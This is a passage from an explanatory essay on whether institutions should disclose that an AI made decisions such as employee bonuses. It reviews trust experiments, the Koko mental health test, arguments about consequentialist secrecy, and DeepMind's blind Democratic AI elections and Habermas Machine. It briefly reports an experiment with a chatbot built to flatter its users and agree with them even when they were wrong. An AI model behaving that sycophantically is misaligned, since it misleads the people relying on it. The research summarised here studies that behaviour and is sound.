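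A law can require that people be told the reasons for a decision without requiring that they be told an AI made it. US credit law entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons, whether a loan officer or a program made the decision. An applicant can then correct a wrong income figure without knowing whether a person or a program relied on it.

Other duties are meant to give people a choice. New York City's ten days' notice leaves time to ask for a different process, and California's notice comes with a right to opt out, but a choice that the employer can refuse is of little use to someone who needs the job. The European Commission says notices under Article 50 should let people make informed decisions about the interaction and "calibrate their trust". On that view, the notice is partly meant to change how people react, so a fall in trust isn't necessarily a bad result.

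Dignity is less evident in these rules. The right to human intervention under the GDPR and British law fits the idea that nobody should be judged by a machine alone, and people can use it without showing that the machine made a mistake. But both laws tie it to contesting the decision. If Ben just wants a person to read his application, he has to ask for that after the software has turned him down.

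## Should an institution disclose AI authorship when disclosure changes acceptance?

The law still lets many institutions choose whether to disclose an AI's role. If a manager reads and signs the AI's bonus proposals, Ben's employer may not have to mention the AI before December 2027. The employer may also expect Ben to think less of his bonus if he knows about the AI, even though the bonus is no worse than one a manager would have set.

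Disclosure can also do harm by raising approval. The Alibaba warehouse workers rated assignments as fairer when the assignments seemed to come from an algorithm, so an employer with a biased bonus program might get fewer complaints by announcing that an AI had decided. The Debrief, a science news site, reports an experiment with short science posts in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. Labeling the posts as AI-generated made false ones seem more credible.

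### What people lose by admitting that they used AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on how people react to someone who admits to using AI. In every experiment, participants trusted that person less than someone who disclosed nothing. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

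Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves.

These experiments measured trust in the person who used the AI, which is different from approval of a decision. Ben could think his €400 was fair and still lose respect for a manager who let software work it out.

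*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) suggests that people expect human effort in writing, thinking and inventing, so work seems less legitimate when AI does part of it. "Legitimate" here means proper for someone in that role, which is broader than being entitled to decide.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), a follow-up study, examined this explanation. Ninety-four people were asked to imagine working in a warehouse and shown a dismissal notice from the managing director to a colleague. Half were then told that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of *d* = 0.46. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87, although a replication found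 the same pattern.

Participants who knew the director had used ChatGPT also found the director's way of working less typical and the director less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann propose that unusual behaviour first catches people's attention and then leads them to question the person's effort and sincerity. They measured these impressions without varying them separately, so the order is uncertain. If they are right, the loss of trust should shrink as AI becomes ordinary at work, even if the work gets no better. The experiment also does not show how people would react if an AI had chosen whom to dismiss, because here it had only helped with the letter.

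Some audiences respond better when AI authorship is disclosed. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts trusted research summaries more, and rated their quality higher, when they knew that a language model had been involved. Many regarded disclosure as good scientific practice. When the experts didn't know who had written a summary, they looked for telltale words such as "delve" instead of judging the science. Employees who expect their company to be open about AI might react the same way, though most aren't machine-learning experts.

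### The incentive to keep quiet

Silence is also risky. Schilke told Ober that trust falls furthest when someone else exposes the AI use, for example with software that detects AI-written text. An institution therefore loses less trust by disclosing AI use than by being exposed, though it loses none by staying silent if nobody finds out.

Suppose that 60% of employees approve of their bonuses when the company says nothing, 55% when it discloses the AI, and 45% when a newspaper exposes it. Disclosure costs 5 points and exposure costs 15. For a single round of bonuses,

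expected cost of silence = chance of exposure × 15 points.

Silence is the cheaper choice if the chance of exposure is below one in three.

Silence can lose more approval than disclosure if the company uses the AI for many years. Suppose the AI's role has a 10% chance of becoming public each year, and approval stays at 45% once it does. Over five years, the yearly losses in approval add up to 25 points with disclosure (5 points a year) and about 20 on average with silence. Over ten years, they add up to 50 points with disclosure and about 62 with silence. A manager who expects to leave within five years therefore benefits from keeping quiet, even though the company loses more approval in the long run.

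Making disclosure compulsory doesn't remove the loss of trust. In the 13 experiments, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to a summary by the journal that published them, OBHDP (2025). A rule can change a company's incentive to disclose only by making exposure more likely or more damaging. In the example, if the company minded a fine as much as losing another 10 points of approval, exposure would be as bad for it as losing 25 points. It would then do better by staying silent only if the chance of exposure were below 20%.

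Schilke and Reimann warn that without enforcement, people who follow a disclosure rule lose trust, while those who ignore the rule keep it. They suggest AI detectors as one means of enforcement, but these look for patterns in text, so they can't show whether an AI set a €400 bonus. An inspector would need records of how the company arrived at the figure, or an employee willing to explain it.

Without reliable disclosure notices, people can suspect anyone of using AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that Amazon readers can suspect any book whose origin they can't check. Enforcing disclosure well would at least protect managers who set bonuses themselves from this suspicion. But people would still compare the AI's bonuses with the managers' and could judge the AI's less favorably.

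### What happened at Koko

Koko is a mental health service whose users send one another messages of support. In October 2022 it let them draft replies with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and then edit, send or reject the drafts. Its co-founder Rob Morris described the test on Twitter in January 2023. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes him as writing that the service had supported about 4,000 people this way. He reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and that response times halved to less than a minute. But he added that it "didn't work" once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages.

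Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress, and that its messages had helped only until the recipients learned the truth. Morris then corrected this in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, explaining that the "people" who had learned about the machine were himself and his team. He said recipients had known all along because the messages carried the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". The company had stopped the test after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile" to the team.

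If this is correct, recipients rated labeled messages highly, which is almost the reverse of what made Koko famous. Nobody outside the company can check this, because Morris had no official data to share, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), a repost of an NBC News report. He also did not describe comparing the same messages with and without the label, which would be needed to measure the effect of disclosure.

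Recipients may not have understood the label either. Graber-Stiehl (2023) reports in *Nature* that before the test, Kokobot offered short openings such as "I've been there". During the test, the people writing replies saw a notice that the bot was "just a robot", but didn't know that GPT-3 was writing its much fuller suggestions. Someone who received a message labelled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot" could reasonably have assumed that a person wrote everything after the first few words.

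The objections concerned consent as much as AI. Critics quoted in New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) complained that no ethics board had reviewed the test beforehand. Morris replied that the test was exempt from informed consent requirements. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that people seeking such support are vulnerable, and that anyone trying an unproven technology on them should "overly disclose" what they are doing. High ratings don't resolve his objection, because someone can agree to receive a message without agreeing to take part in a test.

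### The case for saying nothing

Suppose an AI sets better bonuses than the managers did because it ignores friendships. If employees learn that an AI sets their bonuses and demand the managers back, as Flint returned to human decisions about its pipes, disclosure leaves them worse off. If they object out of prejudice, the employer seems to be giving in to it. Many employers hide applicants' names from recruiters to keep prejudice out of hiring, and hiding the AI from employees looks like the same precaution.

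Some philosophers accept this kind of secrecy in principle. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue in *Secrecy in consequentialism* that if consequences determine what is right, it can sometimes be right to do secretly what would be wrong to do openly. They defend the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who drew this conclusion and added that it "should itself be kept comparatively secret". Bernard Williams called the position "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to the outlook of colonial governors who thought they knew what was best for their subjects.

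One reply is that acceptance isn't consent if it depends on ignorance. If Ben accepts €400 because he wrongly believes his manager assessed his work, he hasn't consented to the way the amount was actually decided. His employer benefits from a mistake it could correct in one sentence, even though it hasn't lied to him.

The reply needs a limit, because people never know everything about what they accept. A patient's consent to an operation is valid even if they would have refused had they known the surgeon's religion. Ben, however, may have reasons to care about the AI's role that have nothing to do with prejudice, such as whether anyone knew about his overtime. A defender of silence could call the AI's role as irrelevant as the surgeon's religion, but Ben's employer is badly placed to decide that, since it gains from his not knowing.

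A second reply is the *publicity test*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Immanuel Kant. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is "incompatible with publicity". John Rawls held that moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know and acknowledge. In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok asked whether a deception could be defended openly before reasonable people, including those it deceives.

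Hiding applicants' names passes the test because it still works when a company announces it. If Ben's company announced that it conceals the AI because employees would otherwise think less of their bonuses, employees would suspect an AI behind every bonus. In the earlier model of people's guesses, the assumed chance of an AI author would rise from 29% to 100%, and approval would fall from 60% to 55%, the same drop that disclosure would have caused. Approval would probably fall further, because employees would also resent the concealment.

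The test can give the wrong answer if it asks only whether a policy would survive publicity. A family hiding refugees from a murderous government is doing nothing wrong, even though it can't make its principle public under that government. Bok's version avoids this problem by asking what reasonable people could accept, but the answer then depends on who counts as reasonable. An employer convinced that its staff are prejudiced will say that reasonable employees wouldn't mind the secrecy.

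Even philosophers who judge rules by their consequences disagree about secrecy. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), Brad Hooker replies to criticism from de Lazari-Radek and Singer. He accepts that moral rules must be fit to teach, to guide people's reactions and to justify one's behaviour to others. The rule "Hide the AI when it helps" fails the last requirement, because nobody can use it to justify a bonus to the person who received it.

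The third reply is that people can't contest what they don't know about. This is only partly true of a single mistake. If Ben's payslip shows that the calculation left out his March project, he can complain without knowing whether a person or a program forgot it. Mistakes that affect many people are harder to find. Suppose the AI marks down everyone who took parental leave, and 40 employees in different branches each suspect their own manager. They have little reason to compare their cases until they learn that one system set all 40 bonuses.

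Together these replies are a strong argument for disclosing when an AI has influenced a decision about someone's pay, job or liberty, but not for disclosing every use of software. An employee doesn't need to know that a program spell-checked their bonus letter, because that gives them nothing to contest.

### What a notice can and can't do

A disclosure has no effect on people who don't notice it. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a short text about diets, food supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written all the texts, but only half the participants got a note saying so, directly below the text. Of the 383 people who got the note, 159 (41.5%) later recalled that the text named a source, and only 135 (35%) said that the source was an AI.

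The note made no detectable difference to how trustworthy, interesting or understandable people found the text. On a seven-point scale, trustworthiness averaged 5.21 with the note and 5.38 without it, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations that chance could explain.

An average like this can hide a larger effect among the people who noticed. If the note affected only the 35% who identified the AI, their trust would have to fall by 0.14 ÷ 0.35 = 0.4 standard deviations to produce the same average, and the data are consistent with anything from about zero to 0.8. König and colleagues found no clear difference in trust between people who noticed a source and the rest. But noticing wasn't random, because people with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify the AI.

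People also rarely passed the information on. Of 569 participants who summarised the text in a message to a friend, only 17 mentioned AI. Colleagues who hear about Ben's bonus from Ben may likewise never hear about the software.

When people do notice a label, it can change only some of their responses to the content. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. Half saw a line at the end saying ChatGPT had generated it, and the rest saw no label. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on worry about online misinformation.

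Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt also told half the participants beforehand what generative AI is and that news media had begun to use it. By a rough calculation from their estimates, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without this explanation and 0.08 with it. This fits Schilke and Reimann's idea that people react to AI use partly because it seems unusual. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so an explanation might have less effect now.

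Both experiments concern texts rather than decisions. Ben will read a letter about his pay more closely than a stranger reads a paragraph about snacks, and he can't ignore a decision about his bonus as he might ignore an article. The British result still suggests that an employer shouldn't assume one label will damage trust in the whole company.

Labels also do little to protect people from a flawed AI. In an experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that flattered its users. Some saw a banner saying only that it was an AI, and others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but didn't reduce its influence on them. This suggests that an employer that knows its bonus program is biased can't make up for the bias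 by putting a warning on the payslip.

### What to put in the notice, and when to send it

*Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites focus groups on news that wanted important uses of AI disclosed in more detail than a bare label gives. But more detail can lower trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with news articles, found that some disclosures lowered trust and others didn't, and describes a trade-off between readers' wish for openness and their trust in the article.

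People's reactions also depend on the reason given for using AI. In *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, Li and Lu (2026) tested ways of disclosing AI-generated news images with 1,171 participants. All the AI images lowered trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, but people reacted better when the organisation said it used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave a simple disclaimer. An employer could similarly say that it uses AI to prevent favouritism, but this would be deceptive if it mainly wanted to save managers' time.

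People can respond better to human review than to an AI acting alone, but worse than to no disclosure of AI use. Yurrita and colleagues compared human review with an AI acting alone and found that a civil servant's decision made the process seem much fairer. Schilke and Reimann compared it with no disclosure and found that trust fell even when people said a human had checked the AI's work. It also helps to say what the reviewer does, since a reader can judge "she changed 12 of the last 200 amounts" better than "a human was involved".

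There is little evidence on when to disclose, so the company has to choose the timing based on the notice's purpose. A notice before the decision lets Ben point out facts the AI might miss, or ask for a person. He also needs reasons afterwards, because the earlier notice can't explain a result that doesn't exist yet. Telling people only afterwards makes it look as though they have caught the company hiding something, and telling only those with poor bonuses would lead everyone to associate the AI with bad news.

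In January, Ben's company might tell him that software will propose his bonus from completed projects and sales figures, and that it has no record of the colleagues he trained. He would learn with his payslip how the software arrived at €400, how often an independent check had found its proposals wrong, and which manager could change the amount. He would have a month to object. The explanation takes half a page, so the sentence saying that an AI proposed the amount should go at the top, where he won't miss it.

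### When approval should change

An employer that wants approval to match the quality of its decisions has to know whether a change in approval after disclosure is warranted. The evidence and procedures that separate doubts about quality from prejudice can help, but the employer shouldn't be the only judge, because it has an interest in dismissing any loss of approval as prejudice and accepting any gain as justified.

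The same notice can also affect people differently. Ben may approve less because the AI ignored his training work, while a colleague approves less because he dislikes computers, and Anna approves more because she distrusts her manager. An employee who believes that only a person should judge another person's work doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table. That employee needs disclosure to ask for a human decision or to argue for one in a staff vote.

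| | The change is warranted | The change is unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval falls** | People have learned of a real fault, such as work the AI can't take into account. Disclose the AI, and correct the fault or stop using it. | People underrate a sound procedure. Disclose the AI with reasons and an independently checked track record, and accept any loss that remains. |
| **Approval rises** | The AI really is more accurate or more impartial. Disclose it, publish the evidence and keep appeals open, because it will still make mistakes. | People credit the AI with an objectivity it lacks. Disclose its error rate and the human choices built into it, and don't advertise the decision as neutral. |

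## When people approved of AI decisions in alignment research, did they know the author?

Ben's employer could defend its bonus software by citing research from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, in which players voted for an AI's rule for dividing money over a human's. But the players didn't know who had designed the rule, so their votes were blind approval, whereas Ben and his colleagues would know that an AI was involved.

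Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) present these elections as part of an approach to alignment in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Developers who build human values into an AI have to decide whose values to use, and their own may be unrepresentative. Koster and colleagues instead trained an AI to design a policy that a majority would vote for, a method they called Democratic AI. They treated its election wins as evidence that the method had worked.

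### The investment game

Four players play a ten-round game. In every round one player, the "head", receives 10 coins. The other three, the "tail" players, each receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared project and keeps the rest. The project multiplies the coins by 1.6, and a "referee" divides the proceeds.

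Each coin a player contributes becomes 1.6 coins, but if the referee divides the pool equally, only 0.4 comes back to that player. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, yet each player earns more by keeping their own coins and taking a share of what the others contribute. Under equal division, contributions fell from round to round.

Koster and colleagues compared the AI's rule with three standard ones. For example, if the head player puts in 5 of 10 coins and each of the three tail players puts in all 4 of theirs, the project turns these 17 coins into 27.2.

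| Rule | How it divides the proceeds | Head receives | Each tail player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 coins for each coin contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Equal division rewards free riders, and the libertarian rule preserves the inequality that players start with. The liberal egalitarian rule encourages players who start with less to contribute but gives the player who starts with the most little reason to, which leaves less to share.

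### Training a rule to win votes

Training an AI on live games would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players. These were neural networks that learned from about 4,000 earlier sets of game data to contribute as people do. The simulated players also voted, using a formula based on how people had voted in pilot games. It divides a player's payout in each round by the coins that player started with, and adds up the results over ten rounds. If this total is *D* higher under rule A than under rule B, then

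chance of voting for A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.4 × *D*)).

For example, a tail player who starts each round with 4 coins might receive a total of 60 coins under A and 56 under B. Dividing these totals by 4 gives 15 and 14, so *D* is 1 and the player has about an 80% chance of voting for A.

The AI was a separate neural network that took the players' starting coins and contributions in each round and returned each player's share of the proceeds. Koster and colleagues adjusted it 10,000 times to win more votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other standard rules in simulated elections. The resulting rule was broadly liberal egalitarian but harsher on free riders, paying almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

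New human players then tried two rules for ten rounds each and voted for one. The more votes a rule got, the more likely the group was to play four more paid rounds under it, so players had a financial reason to vote for the rule they preferred. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. When players' starting coins were most unequal, its share against the liberal egalitarian rule fell to 47.4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

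Koster and colleagues also tested the AI against people. They trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Then 244 new players played under both the AI and a human referee, in groups where one player had 10 coins and the others had 4. The AI won 63.3% of votes according to the preprint and 62.4% according to the journal article, though the article's vote count (138 of 219) gives 63.0%. Human referees had given players with 4 coins too little credit for contributing a large share of them.

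### What the players knew

The screens identified the two referees only as "A" and "B", each with its own colour and symbol. Games with a human referee looked the same to players as games between two automatic rules. Koster and colleagues made the AI wait before announcing each division, using delays recorded from people in a pilot, so that players wouldn't prefer it because it let them earn money faster. The AI took 40 seconds on average and the human referees took 33. The delay also removed an obvious clue to which referee was a machine.

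Hiding the author kept people's opinions about AI from affecting the vote. That was a sensible way to find out which division of the money people prefer, but it means the elections can't show whether people would accept an AI dividing it.

In the journal version, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that players who knew the referees' identities "might have preferred human over agent referees simply for this reason". They add that people often trust AI with tasks that seem too complex for humans, so disclosure could also have helped the AI, and they leave the question to future studies. The preprint's discussion does not mention this limit.

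Both versions reject an "AI government". Koster and colleagues want AI to propose policies and elected people to decide whether to adopt them. Honest disclosure would then mean telling people that an AI designed the rule and a parliament passed it. This might reduce approval less than disclosing that software set a bonus by itself, since giving a human the final say closed the gap in Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues' court experiments.

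People can also approve of an allocation rule while knowing that it is an algorithm. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe a change in how the United States allocates donated kidneys. After years of public consultation, a new algorithm weighed ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. But the process took 20 years, and people had worked out the rule themselves. The praise therefore shows that patients can accept a formula they helped to shape, but not whether they would accept one that an AI devised.

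### How many supporters could the AI's rule lose?

In its closest election, the AI's rule received 951 of 1,744 votes. If 80 of its supporters (8.4%) had learned who the author was and switched to the other rule, the AI's rule would have lost by 871 to 873.

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule | Supporters who would have to switch for it to lose | As a share of its supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 513 of 776 | 126 | 25% |
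| Libertarian rule | 450 of 740 | 81 | 18% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 951 of 1,744 | 80 | 8% |
| Trained human referees | 138 of 219 | 29 | 21% |

These are net figures, so if disclosure also won over 20 opponents who trust software more than people, 100 supporters would have to leave before the AI's rule lost its closest election.

Nobody knows how many would switch, and we can't estimate the number from experiments in which people rate decisions. The earlier conversion is for people who approve or disapprove of a single decision, whereas the players chose between two rules after ten rounds of each, with their own money at stake. We therefore can't apply it to the average effect that Zehnle and colleagues found (*d* = −0.21) and conclude that the AI's 54.5% would fall to about 46%.

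Many supporters of the AI's rule may stick with it even if they learn that an AI wrote it, because they expect to earn more under it. When Koster and colleagues questioned players after the vote, the best predictor of how they had voted was which referee they thought would leave them better off. The vote counts show the same pattern. In the election against the libertarian rule where tail players had 4 coins, 92 of 108 tail players voted for the AI's rule, but only 4 of 36 head players did. A tail player who turned against the AI on principle would have expected to earn less. Support for the AI's rule may have been more fragile in the election against the liberal egalitarian rule, because the two rules are similar and a player who expects to earn about the same under either is freer to vote based on who wrote them.

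Disclosure might even have increased votes for the AI. Chugunova and Luhan's participants mostly chose the algorithm when they knew which decision-maker it was, though they chose before seeing any result.

Disclosure could also change which rule is most popular. The simulated players voted only on payouts, so the AI could not learn from training that people might judge a division by its author. If every AI-designed rule lost the same number of votes when people knew the author, the AI would still have found the best available rule, though with a smaller majority. But people may mind some rules more than others when they come from an AI, as participants in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* did with low offers in the dictator game. If players also mind it more when an AI referee pays free riders almost nothing, a more lenient rule might win once they know the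 author.

Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), members of the same group, raise the issue more generally in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of research that uses AI to design auctions, taxes and ways of sharing money. They warn that people's responses to automated systems "may differ sharply" from their responses to systems that humans designed. They treat this as a problem for modelling human behaviour, and do not report an election in which voters were told who or what had designed the systems.

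### The Habermas Machine

Another DeepMind project told its participants about the AI. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups of people who disagree.

Groups of about five people in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted 16 possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system then used these predicted rankings to simulate an election and returned the winning statement. Participants rated and ranked several such statements, criticised the most popular one and received revised versions.

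Tessler and colleagues made participants aware that an algorithm had written the statements, so the 200 people in a virtual citizens' assembly, who were chosen to represent the UK population, knew this when they rated the statements highly. But these sessions had no comparison group that believed a person had written the statements or was told nothing about the author, so they don't show whether knowing about the algorithm raised or lowered the ratings. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first versions in 64% to 68% of comparisons. Knowing the author probably doesn't explain this preference, because the same system wrote both versions.

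The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and trained one member of each group as a mediator, who earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The others saw one statement from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but participants still agreed with them more than with the mediators' after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length.

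The article's main text does not specify whether participants knew which statement came from the machine. If they didn't, the 56% reflects choices made without knowing who wrote each statement, although people knew an algorithm was involved somewhere. The machine's lead would then disappear if disclosure reversed 6 of every 56 choices in its favour, about 11%. If participants did know, its statements won despite any aversion to the machine, or partly because people expected software to be neutral. A group of 155 outside raters thought the machine's statements less likely to express the writer's own opinion, so apparent neutrality may be part of their appeal.

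Tessler and colleagues accept that some people may object in principle to a computer generating political ideas. In the 2026 paper on AI mediation, Tessler, Evans and colleagues add that people may resist an algorithm's results even when they are better than a human's. They suggest letting a human facilitator edit the machine's drafts, and letting participants see and correct its predictions of their preferences. The second suggestion would let people check the system, but a facilitator who barely edits the drafts could make the system more acceptable without improving it.

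Objections to AI may also keep people from taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, gave German survey respondents descriptions of public deliberation in which either AI or humans did tasks such as moderating the discussion. Respondents were less willing to join when AI did the work, and they expected the deliberation to be lower in quality. Experience may change people's minds, and these respondents had only read a description, while the Habermas Machine's participants had used the system. But a citizens' assembly that measures approval only among those who attend will miss everyone who stayed away because of the AI.

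An AI can contribute usefully to a discussion after people are told what it is, whether or not they approve of it. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a chatbot joined discussions after two, five and eight minutes and introduced an argument that nobody had raised. It widened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI.

### Moral Turing tests

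In a Turing test, people try to tell a machine's answers from a human's. Researchers have adapted the test to moral questions, asking people to rate the answers as well as guess their source. Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 US adults to rate explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong. Undergraduates wrote some of the explanations and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the rest. Participants rated GPT-4's moral reasoning higher than the undergraduates' on almost every measure.

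At that stage the participants didn't know that an AI was involved. *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Reasoning* (Lennon, 2024) reports that Aharoni and colleagues showed them the two sets of answers side by side. The researchers asked them to identify the source only after they had rated the answers. Many participants probably assumed that people had written both sets, as Zhu and Molnar's participants did with an email of undisclosed origin. The ratings therefore measure how good GPT-4's answers seem to people who aren't thinking about AI.

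The high ratings may also reflect good writing more than good moral judgement. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's advantage to its style and notes that the experiment used only ten pairs of answers. Undergraduates are also a modest standard for moral reasoning, and beating them in a blind rating doesn't show that an AI would beat an experienced judge or a good manager.

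In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied how people's agreement with a moral judgement relates to who they think wrote it. They collected judgements on 60 ethical scenarios from people and from GPT-3.5-family language models. The 230 participants in their experiments favoured the models' justifications, but tended to disagree with a judgement if they suspected a model had written it. Garcia and colleagues call this a strong anti-AI bias.

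Their result fits a disclosure effect, but people formed these suspicions themselves, and may have done so because they already disagreed. Someone who finds a judgement cold or absurd may conclude that a machine wrote it, just as viewers in *Beauty Is Human* tended to think that people had made the artworks they liked.

An invented example shows how large a gap this could produce. Suppose a participant reads 100 judgements and agrees with 60 before thinking about who wrote them. The participant then suspects that an AI wrote 40% of the judgements they agree with and 70% of those they disagree with.

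| | Agrees | Disagrees | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects an AI | 24 | 28 | 46% |
| Suspects a human | 36 | 12 | 75% |

Agreement is 29 percentage points lower for judgements that people suspect an AI made, although the suspicion hasn't changed any opinions. To measure how the named author affects agreement, researchers would have to choose at random which judgements to attribute to an AI, as in a label experiment.

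Garcia and colleagues found differences in style that gave participants some help in telling human explanations from the models'. The human explanations used pronouns differently, and the models' were more analytical and pedantic. A polished answer could therefore earn a higher rating for quality but also reveal that an AI wrote it, so approval in such a test may not be fully blind even if nobody discloses the author.

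### What raters know in preference training

Developers also use human approval to train ordinary chatbots. In *preference training*, people compare two or more answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Unlike the voters in Koster and colleagues' elections, these raters usually know they are judging an AI.

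The Habermas Machine learned in a similar way. Its participants ranked statements that they knew came from an algorithm, and Tessler and colleagues used the rankings to train the model that predicts people's preferences. They converted each ranking into pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that gives every answer a score:

chance that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

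If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, people prefer A about 73% of the time. Suppose that knowing an AI wrote an answer lowers its score by 0.5. If people know an AI wrote both answers, the difference is still 1, so they still prefer A about 73% of the time. If they know an AI wrote only A, its score falls to 1.5 and they prefer it 62% of the time. If A lost a full point instead, that would drop to 50%.

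A general dislike of AI therefore hardly affects a comparison between two AI answers, but it can change the result of a comparison between an AI and a human. The same applies to HCMD-zero, a successor to Democratic AI from Tacchetti and colleagues. During training, players vote between two versions of the AI's rule, and the researchers use the votes to improve the next version. After about seven cycles, players preferred the rule to strong rules devised by people. Disclosure would probably have little effect on votes between two AI versions, but it could change the result against the human rules.

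Whether raters know the author does matter for content that people judge differently when it comes from an AI. "I know exactly how you feel" may comfort someone who believes a friend wrote it but seem false to a rater who knows that software did. Training on informed ratings would discourage a chatbot from writing such things, and training on blind ratings would encourage it. Developers who want a chatbot to behave in ways that people accept from an AI therefore need raters who know that an AI wrote the responses.

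Even raters who know that an AI wrote the answers seldom judge decisions about themselves. They compare answers to requests that often came from other people, and they have little reason to ask whether an AI should be answering. Suppose Ben's employer trained software to split bonuses by asking staff to choose between pairs of splits the software had proposed. Ben could consistently prefer splits that count his training work, and the software would learn to count it. His choices would look the same whether he was happy for software to set his pay or wanted his manager to do it.

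## How should approval be measured if it depends on the label?

The question "Do people approve of what the AI does?" can mean at least four things, and an AI system can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four questions in one

| Measure | Question for Ben | What a high figure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Blind approval | Is this a good split? (He doesn't know who made it.) | The AI makes decisions that people like |
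| Informed approval | Is this a good split? (He knows that an AI made it.) | People accept these decisions from this AI |
| Considered approval | Is it still a good split, now that you know the true reasons, have heard the objections and have had time to think? | The decisions fit what people value once they understand them |
| Consent | Should this AI have the power to set bonuses, even when it gives you less than you hoped for? | The AI has a role that people agreed to give it |

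High approval on one measure doesn't guarantee high approval on the next. The elections in DeepMind's Democratic AI project measured blind approval, so they are evidence only about how the AI divided money, not about its role. Considered approval can be lower than informed approval, for example if Ben learns that the software ignored the colleagues he trained. Consent covers decisions that nobody has seen yet, so researchers should ask for it before people know their results. It counts only if people are free to refuse.

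People can prefer what an AI produces and still choose to get it from a human, even when they know the source. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked 152 people to imagine painful events, such as a father's death. For each event, participants chose whether a human or an AI would comfort them, then read a reply that really came from that source. They chose the human 57% of the time but rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. A later experiment used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality, including some written by trained crisis responders. The AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 points, and people chose the human 62% of the time.

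Although choosing who comforts you is very different from giving someone power over your pay, ratings and choices didn't match in either study. A researcher would have predicted the wrong choice from the ratings alone in the comfort study, and the wrong ratings from the choices alone in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment.

### Separating the decision from its label

To find out how much approval depends on the decision and how much on the label, researchers can cross the true author with the stated author. Suppose an AI and a manager each propose bonus splits, and four groups of employees judge them. These invented figures show the percentage who approve:

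| | Told "a human" | Told "an AI" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Human-made | 64 | 55 | 59.5 |
| Average | 67 | 57.5 | |

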